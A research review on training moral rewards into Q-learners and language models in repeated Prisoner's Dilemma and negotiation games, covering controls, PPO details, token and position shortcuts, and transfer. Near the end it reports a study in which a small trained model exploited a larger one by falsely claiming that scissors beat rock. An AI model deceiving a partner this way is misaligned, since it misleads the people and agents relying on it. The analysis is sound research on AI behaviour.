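Even a reliable difference from the baseline might not come from the reward's moral content, because adding a term also changes the size and variability of the agent's reward, and either could affect learning. Three controls address this: varying the term's weight, replacing it with a term of equal size but no moral content, and removing it after training.

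Increasing the weight w in steps gives a dose-response test. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) uses a suitable reward: the agent's own points plus the other player's points multiplied by the pair's genetic similarity. This is the weighted reward from the discussion of payoff matrices, with similarity as w. A fully trained Q-learner takes whichever move has the higher value, so its cooperation rate should jump at a threshold instead of rising gradually. Against a player that always cooperates, the jump should occur at w = 1/2 on the 4-3-2-1 matrix and at w = 1/3 on the 4-3-1-0 matrix. If the threshold differs between the matrices as predicted, a general disturbance of learning is an unlikely explanation.

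The 2023 threshold of 0.8 for the equality-kindness mixture comes from a sweep of this kind, with β at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The sweep included no value between 0.8 and 1, so it cannot locate the threshold more precisely. Raising β also reduces the weight on kindness, so the sweep changes both weights at once.

Language models show most clearly why a reward term without moral content is needed. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers. Other model families improved little or got worse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting findings about the cause. One possibility it discusses is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that random rewards can strengthen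 useful behaviour a model can already produce. A language model that already tends to cooperate might likewise cooperate more after any training.

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) used a random reward with the same range as a score for moral reasoning, but notes that it only partly controls for a norm-based reward that rarely applies. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds an inverted reward, given for wrong answers. The antisocial agents in the 2024 population study are the equivalent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

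Another option is a penalty attached to the wrong condition. The table gives predictions for an agent that plays a random opponent and receives the 4-3-2-1 game reward plus the listed term. These predictions were derived here and hold at any discount factor, because a random opponent does not react to the agent's moves.

| Added term | After the opponent cooperates | After the opponent defects | Cooperation rate |
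|---|---|---|---|
| None | Defect | Defect | 0% |
| Norm penalty of 0.5 | Defect | Defect | 0% |
| Norm penalty of 5 | Cooperate | Defect | 50% |
| Penalty of 5 in a random half of rounds | Defect | Defect | 0% |
| Penalty of 5 for defecting after a defection | Defect | Cooperate | 50% |

The random penalty lowers the value of both moves equally. It also adds noise to the Q-values, but at a learning rate of 0.01 the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.18 (computed here), too small to often reverse a one-point gap. The penalty in the last row is the same size as the norm penalty and can apply as often. It produces the same cooperation rate but the opposite conditional policy. An experimenter would need the four probabilities to distinguish the agent that follows the norm from the one that does the reverse.

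The third control is to remove the moral term and continue training on the game reward. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* instead switches from the game reward to a moral one halfway through training. That tests whether the moral reward can change a selfish strategy, but not whether the new strategy lasts after the moral reward is removed.

Removing the moral term can give a misleading result if exploration is off. As calculated earlier, a kindness agent trained against a constant cooperator would begin to defect about 290 rounds after losing its bonus. An agent trained on the norm penalty alone would never defect. When the penalty is removed, its Q-values after mutual cooperation are 0 for cooperating and −5 for defecting. On the game reward alone, the value for cooperating rises towards 30, while the value for defecting stays at −5 because the agent never tries defection again (computed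 here). The norm agent would appear to have the more durable morality, but only because it never learns that defection now earns a higher reward. The experimenter should therefore turn exploration back on when removing the term, and should also keep training a second copy of the agent with the term in place to check that additional training alone does not change the strategy.

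## Running the test on language models

A language model can replace the Q-learner while the payoff matrix, the moral reward and the opponent stay the same. Unlike the Q-learner, the model reads a description of the game, answers in words, and starts with tendencies from its earlier training, which probably included plenty of text about the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The central study is *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025 by the group that ran the 2023 and 2024 experiments.

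### Prompts, tokens and old habits

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this test, the experimenter gives the model a prompt with the payoffs and the result of the previous round, and asks for one of two permitted answers, each standing for a move. Researchers often use neutral labels for the moves because the model has seen the words "cooperate" and "defect" before and may respond to them instead of the payoffs.

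*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* trains its model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO makes an answer more probable if its reward was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower, and it limits how much a single update can change the model. There is no separate exploration schedule here, so the model gives each answer only as often as its own probabilities produce it. A model that starts out cooperating 99 times in 100 will therefore take a while to learn what reward defection brings.

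PPO trainers for language models usually also charge the model for drifting away from its original behaviour. verl, an open-source training library, lets the experimenter keep the size of this charge fixed or have it adjust during training. Call the size k, and suppose that cooperating earns Δ more reward than defecting. If training runs to completion, then

final odds of cooperating = original odds × e^(Δ/k).

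Suppose the original model cooperates 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1. Under the game reward from the 4-3-1-0 matrix, Δ is −1 for a short-sighted learner. The trained model then cooperates about 3% of the time with k = 0.2, but still about 60% of the time with k = 1 (computed here). An experimenter who set k too high could conclude that the game reward hardly matters.

Under the norm penalty, both moves earn zero after the opponent has defected. Δ is then zero, so by the same formula the model should keep whatever tendency it had before training. Its behaviour in that state depends on how its developers had already trained it, whereas a Q-learner's depends on how the program breaks ties.

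### The design of the 2025 study

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma2-2b, an open-weight Google model with about two billion parameters, very small by current standards. It played the 4-3-1-0 game with a memory of one round. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated it with five random seeds. The opponent was either tit-for-tat or a second language model that was also learning.

The test used four rewards: the game reward, a norm penalty of 3, the utilitarian reward, and the game reward combined with the norm penalty. The model received a penalty of 6 for any answer other than the two permitted tokens.

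The norm penalty would not work properly without that last deduction. A model that answered with nonsense would never defect against a cooperator, so it would receive zero, the same as a model that kept the norm perfectly. The worst reward for a permitted move is −3 (computed here), so a deduction of 6 makes nonsense the worst choice under all four rewards.

The next table gives the best moves for a short-sighted learner and for a patient learner (discount factor 0.9) playing against tit-for-tat. All of these moves were derived for this report.

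| Reward | Short-sighted, after a cooperation | Short-sighted, after a defection | Patient, against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward | Defect | Defect | Always cooperate |
| Norm penalty | Cooperate | No preference | No preference after a defection |
| Utilitarian | Cooperate | Cooperate | Always cooperate |
| Game reward plus norm penalty | Cooperate | Defect | Always cooperate |

Only the two rewards that contain game points can reveal whether the model looks ahead.

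### What each reward produced

Against tit-for-tat, the model trained on the game reward learned to defect. The utilitarian model and the model trained on the norm penalty both learned to cooperate. The norm-penalty model almost stopped defecting against a cooperating opponent. It also tended to cooperate after a defection, although its reward did not favour that. The drift charge could explain this if Gemma2-2b already tended to cooperate before training. Spillover between states, suggested earlier for the 2024 neural networks, is another possible explanation.

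With the combined reward, the model mostly followed the norm but kept defecting in some of the remaining rounds, roughly as expected of a short-sighted learner rather than a patient one.

Training against a second learning model produced broadly the same contrast between selfish and moral rewards, though these results are harder to interpret.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on the game reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for the next 500. The model moved away from its selfish strategy. This is a harder test than using a moral reward from the start, because the first 500 episodes make cooperation rare and PPO can reinforce only answers the model samples.

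The utilitarian reward gives the selfish model feedback more often than the norm penalty does. In every round, the utilitarian reward is 2 higher for cooperating than for defecting, whatever the opponent does. The norm penalty applies only after the opponent has cooperated, and tit-for-tat stops cooperating with a constant defector. The selfish model can therefore incur the penalty only at the start of an episode or after it has cooperated by chance (derived here). If the norm penalty took longer to change the selfish model, that would not show that selfish habits are more resistant to norms than to concern for the total.

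### Did later rounds count?

The researchers describe the selfish model's defection against tit-for-tat as an equilibrium. That is true of a single round, but in repeated play with these payoffs, a selfish player facing tit-for-tat should cooperate once its discount factor reaches 1/3. At a discount factor of 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 and steady defection 13 (this report's calculation). If the model gave later rounds substantial weight, it had not found its best reply.

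The more likely explanation is that the training never credited an answer with its effects on later rounds. The study used TRL, an open-source library for training language models by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, a set of undated notes on the library, shows its usual PPO loop, in which the program generates a response to each prompt, scores each response and passes the scores to the trainer. In that loop, the trainer receives a separate reward for each response, but no information that the next prompt describes a later round of the same game or that a bad result in that round followed from the earlier answer.

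The discount factor in the code, gamma, discounts reward from one token to the next within an answer, rather than between rounds of the game. The advantage routine in verl, adapted from TRL's PPO trainer, takes gamma along with the rewards and estimated values for the answer's tokens. Someone who saw gamma set to 1 in a configuration file might think the model was perfectly patient, but its discount factor between rounds was effectively zero.

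This evidence is indirect because it concerns how the library normally works, and a researcher can add up the rewards from several rounds before passing them to it. Still, the selfish model's defection and the defection that remained under the combined reward are both consistent with a learner trained on one round at a time.

An easy way to check whether the published selfish baseline was short-sighted is to reward each move with the points from that round plus the points from the next. Two rounds are enough because tit-for-tat reacts only to the last move. With the 4-3-1-0 payoffs, cooperating loses the model 1 point now and gains it 3 in the next round, whichever move it makes then (computed here). The selfish model should now learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat. If it does, the published baseline was short-sighted, and cooperating with tit-for-tat does not distinguish the moral models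 from a competent selfish one.

Even so, the moral rewards probably did change the model's behaviour. The selfish and moral models were all short-sighted, so their different rewards are a good explanation for their different moves. But this comparison doesn't show that a selfish model would have defected however well it had learned.

### An instruction that contradicts the reward

Every prompt in the study included an instruction to get the highest score, even when the reward was a moral one. This instruction matched the selfish model's reward, but the utilitarian and norm-penalty models lost reward for following it.

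This is good design in one respect, because the prompt is the same for all four rewards and so cannot explain the differences between them. It also makes cooperation harder to dismiss as obedience. But it is unclear what the moral models learned to do with the instruction. They might have learned to ignore it, to read "score" as something shared, or to prefer one answer regardless of the rest of the prompt.

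Testing the trained models with other instructions would help. One version could ask for the highest joint score, another could give no goal, and a third could state that the score is the total over all rounds. A model that has learned to cooperate regardless of the prompt should behave the same way under each.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested models with no extra training on repeated play. They found that a brief reminder to maximise the total payoff across rounds made several reasoning models (models that write out their working before answering) more reciprocal. A selfish baseline whose prompt leaves the time horizon vague may therefore defect partly because of how it interprets "highest score".

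### Transfer to other games

The researchers next tested the trained models on four games not used in training: the Stag Hunt, Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, and a coordination game in which both players score higher when both defect than when both cooperate. In Bach or Stravinsky, both players want their choices to match, but each prefers a different match.

According to the lead author's summary of *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, the norm transferred better to these games than the utilitarian policy did. Transfer was measured by moral regret, the shortfall from the best moral reward available.

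This ranking is weaker evidence about the two moralities than it seems, because the norm is much easier to satisfy. A model can get zero norm regret in all five games by always cooperating, without reading the payoffs, but the utilitarian standard depends on them. In the study's version of Chicken, a utilitarian should defect against a cooperator, and one that cooperates instead has a regret of 1 per round (computed here). Two models would therefore produce the reported ranking even if both always cooperated.

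The coordination game is the clearest case. Joint defection gave both players more than joint cooperation, so a model that had learned to maximize the total payoff should have defected, but the utilitarian model cooperated. It seems to have learned a habit of choosing the cooperative option, which had always produced the larger total in training.

This is not very surprising for a model trained on one matrix, where "maximise the sum" and "cooperate" earned the same reward in every round. To teach a model the principle, an experimenter has to train it on several matrices, including some where defecting produces the larger total. The test should then use games where the two standards require different moves. One such game is Chicken against a constant cooperator, in which the norm-penalty model should cooperate and the utilitarian model should defect.

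### Swapped tokens and reversed matrices

The utilitarian model, at least, seems to have learned something about cooperation, though two of the study's own checks suggest the models may have learned less.

In the first check, the researchers swapped the meanings of the two answer tokens, so the token for defection now meant cooperation. The selfish model then looked moral. A model that had learned to maximize points should have switched to the other token, but this one stayed closer to its old answer. In the second check, the researchers reversed the order of the payoff matrix in the prompt, with a similar effect.

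These results suggest different shortcuts. A model may have learned to print a particular token, or to choose whichever option the prompt lists last. The table gives the move each rule would produce for a selfish model, assuming that the swap doesn't change the listing order and the reversal doesn't change the meanings. The predictions were derived for this report.

| What the selfish model learned | Original prompt | Meanings swapped | Order reversed | Both changes |
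|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the move that pays more | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Print the rewarded token | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Choose the option listed last | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |

Under this interpretation, a model that looks moral after either change is following position more than the token itself. The best way to confirm this would be to check the fourth column. Real models may well mix the rules, and models trained from five seeds may not all have learned the same one.

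The problem is just as serious for the moral models, though harder to see. A "utilitarian" model that always prints the first token gets a perfect record on the original prompt, even if it has learned nothing about the other player's points. It should start defecting when the tokens' meanings are swapped.

Varying the prompt during training would fix this. If the program assigns the tokens at random in every round and shuffles the order of the outcomes, a selfish model that follows a token or a position defects only half the time. On 4-3-1-0, it then scores half a point less per round than a model that reads the payoffs (computed here). Half a point is a weak incentive for a small model, so training would probably take longer, but the experimenter would no longer have to guess what the model had learned.

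Paraphrasing the prompt is not enough to detect a model that picks its answer by position, because a paraphrase can leave every option where it was. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, which tests untrained models, compares original prompts with three paraphrases for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and finds an average difference of only 1.8 percentage points in cooperation. This suggests that wording has little effect on how often these two models cooperate.

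### When training does credit later rounds

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models on whole games, so that an answer received credit for what happened in later rounds. They started from several open-weight model families and relabelled the moves as A and B. Each model played against itself and learned only from its own points.

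All the models initially scored more points than constant defection would earn, but all drifted towards defection during training. Crediting later rounds was therefore not enough to make two selfish learners cooperate, which agrees with the results for Q-learners.

The researchers then applied Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method described earlier, which uses no moral reward. In the ablation runs, each with three seeds, models trained with the full method averaged 2.96 points per round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Models trained without the opponent-shaping term averaged 1.0 and ended up playing greedily in every seed. The successful models cooperated with cooperators and with each other, and they lost only the first round against an opponent that always defected.

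This is a much harder baseline for a moral reward to beat. A selfish objective with a suitable algorithm produced a model that cooperates but defends itself, which is what the combined reward in the Gemma study was meant to produce.

However, the method wasn't fully reliable, as two of the eight seeds in the main experiments settled on greedy play. With six successes in eight, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 35% to 97% (computed here). The method also failed on another model family. Three runs with Olmo3 7B broke down into malformed output, though the researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model.

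Piche and colleagues also tested the utilitarian reward, which they call "sum of rewards", in a negotiation game called Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each round. Their private hands of rock, paper or scissors determine which player values a coin at 10 and which at 1. They exchange messages, and then each submits a claim. If both claim all ten coins, they get five each. Their combined reward is highest when the player with the lower value leaves all the coins to the other, and over time each player has the higher value about equally often.

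The table gives average rewards per round for models based on Qwen-2.5-7B, over eight seeds.

| First model | Second model | First model's reward | Second model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Utilitarian | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |

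Two utilitarian models came close to the maximum of 50 each. A utilitarian model facing a selfish one got less than a selfish model would have got in its place. So a utilitarian language model that negotiates in plain English shares the main weakness of the utilitarian Q-learners, which is that selfish partners exploit them.

Opponent shaping gives models more protection against selfish opponents but loses some of the gains from cooperation. Its models earned about 8 points less with each other than utilitarian models did, but about 9 points more against a selfish model (computed here). Which difference matters more depends on how common selfish models are.

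In another experiment, the researchers froze an Advantage Alignment model, whose policy resembles tit-for-tat, and trained a new model against it on the new model's own reward. The new model learned to cooperate. The experiment seems to use Trust-and-Split rather than the matrix game, so it doesn't replicate the Gemma study. But it shows that a selfish language model trained on whole games can learn to cooperate with an opponent that retaliates, which the published selfish baseline failed to do.

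### Training on worked answers

A model can also learn a preference by imitation. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) worked out the best choices in three economic games under two utility functions. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on a small set of examples containing these solutions and the reasoning behind them. One version learned from the choices of *homo economicus*, a self-interested player, and the other from those of *homo moralis*, who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

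The usual definition of *homo moralis* comes from the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013). If π(x, y) is a player's payoff from using strategy x against strategy y, the player maximises

(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x).

The second term is what the player would earn if the opponent used the same strategy. The weight κ (kappa) runs from 0, pure self-interest, to 1, a purely Kantian player. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator is better when

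κ > (T − R) / (T − P),

and cooperating with a defector is better when

κ > (P − S) / (R − S).

With payoffs of 4-3-1-0, both thresholds are 1/3. With 5-3-1-0, they are 1/2 and 1/3 (all derived here). The formula for the first threshold also gives the discount factor at which a selfish player stops preferring steady defection against tit-for-tat. A *homo moralis* player acts as if its opponent might copy its move, and tit-for-tat does copy it, one round later.

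Lu and colleagues used a sequential version of the game, in which the second player sees the first player's move. This changes the moral prediction because a strategy now includes separate responses to cooperation and defection. If everyone opens with cooperation, the response to defection is never used, so it doesn't affect the Kantian term and depends only on self-interest. With κ a little below 1, *homo moralis* cooperates first, returns cooperation and returns defection (derived here for the three matrices used throughout), so this utility, unlike the utilitarian reward, protects a player whose opponent defects first.

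The researchers report that both fine-tuned models followed their target preferences more consistently than the original GPT-4o, which cooperated too much and paid too little attention to the payoffs. Agreement with those preferences in the training games is weak evidence, because the training data included worked answers to those games. The circularity objection is stronger here than for training with a reward, where the agent has to find the behaviour itself.

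Their tests outside those games are more informative. In one, the models set prices for two competing firms over repeated rounds. When the prompt encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o charged nearly the monopoly price, the self-interested model charged less, and the moral model charged the least, but still more than the competitive equilibrium price. When the prompt stressed competition, the self-interested model charged the equilibrium price and the moral model charged much less.

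The moral model's behaviour benefits customers, but it is hard to reconcile with the formula. If the payoffs are the firms' profits, π(x, x) is the profit when both firms charge the same price, and that is highest at the monopoly price. Any κ above zero should therefore push the price up from the competitive level (derived here), but the moral model moved it down. Perhaps the model had learned a loose association between moral reasoning and generosity, and applied it to customers, who do not appear in the formula. Like Gemma in the coordination game, it produced behaviour that many people would call moral, but not the behaviour its training objective implies.

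### How models play without moral training

All these experiments change a model that already has some way of playing the game. How it plays before the change depends heavily on the model and the prompt.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* tests nine untrained models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. Each game has a neutral version and three moral versions, which involve honouring a contract with a business partner, protecting users' privacy and avoiding a harmful production process. The prompts set no explicit goal. The models play each version against two fixed opponents, with and without a threat of elimination for low earnings, which makes 32 set-ups. Each model plays every set-up with five seeds.

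The "morality score" is the model's rate of cooperation or, in the public goods game, the share it contributes. "Opponent alignment" measures how often the model matches the opponent's previous move. The table gives both as percentages for five of the models, averaged over the two games.

| Model | Morality, neutral | Morality, moral setting | Opponent alignment, moral setting |
|---|---|---|---|
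| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 | 57.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 | 60.7 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.0 | 7.9 | 55.6 |

Moral settings raised cooperation in all nine models, by as much as 48 points for GPT-4o. Because changing the story can have such a large effect, an experimenter who trains a model with a moral reward should make sure that the prompt isn't causing some of the cooperation credited to the reward.

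The morality score needs to be read together with the alignment score. The fixed opponents are a constant cooperator and a constant defector, so tit-for-tat would score about 50 on morality and 100 on alignment, while an unconditional cooperator would score 100 and 50 (computed here). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's middling morality score therefore seems to come partly from reciprocity, while GPT-4o-mini's higher score comes from cooperating with little regard to what the opponent does. Treating unconditional cooperation as more moral than reciprocity is an ethical judgment built into the score's definition.

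The privacy scenario shows another limit of payoffs as a measure of morality. If both companies respect privacy, they split the new users evenly, and if only one violates it, that company gets 75% and the other 25%. The companies' total is the same in both cases, so a utilitarian reward based on the two players' points would be the same whether a company exploited a privacy-respecting rival or cooperated with it (computed here). The violation harms users, who are not in the matrix, so a moral reward of the kind in this literature would need an extra term for them.

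Jung and colleagues examined how open-weight models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters respond to different kinds of partners. Using the 5-3-1-0 payoff matrix, each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of two extortionate and two generous strategies. One measure is the model's cooperation rate with generous opponents minus its rate with extortionate ones. Another is its cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after the opponent has exploited it.

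Jung and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to take the immediate payoff and lose the benefits of long-term cooperation, while models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating with partners that exploited them. They call this second pattern "passive compliance". But a patient selfish player should also cooperate with an extortioner, so it would show no difference on the first measure either. Jung and colleagues judge the models against human behaviour, and people tend to resist extortion, but the compliant models may have been playing well if judged by points.

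Language models did better in other tests. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered untrained models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies and found that they did about as well as the best of them, sometimes better. When an opponent changed its strategy during a game, the models adjusted within a few rounds. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that combining repeated play with competition between groups sustained cooperation in Qwen3 14b and Phi4 reasoning, but not in Cogito 14b, the third model tested.

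A model that scores well in a tournament can still be exploited by an opponent trained specifically against it. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against a much larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, which they kept frozen and ran with little reasoning. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the small model had begun to exploit the large one. It sometimes did this by misstating which hand wins, for instance claiming that scissors beat rock, and the large model accepted the claim. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

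Most of the models in these studies are small or have since been replaced, and none is among the strongest available in late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current frontier model would play. They do show that an untrained model is not a neutral starting point, since one may cooperate in three-quarters of rounds and another in almost none.

That affects the comparison between selfish and moral training. Suppose a model cooperates with a constant cooperator 80% of the time before training, 5% after training on the game reward and 95% after training on a moral reward. The trained models differ by 90 points, but only 15 of those come from the moral reward; the other 75 come from the game reward reducing the model's existing cooperation. If the model had started at 10%, the moral reward would account for 85 of the 90 points. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs to measure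 the untrained model's conditional policy with the same prompts and under all four arrangements of tokens and matrix order.
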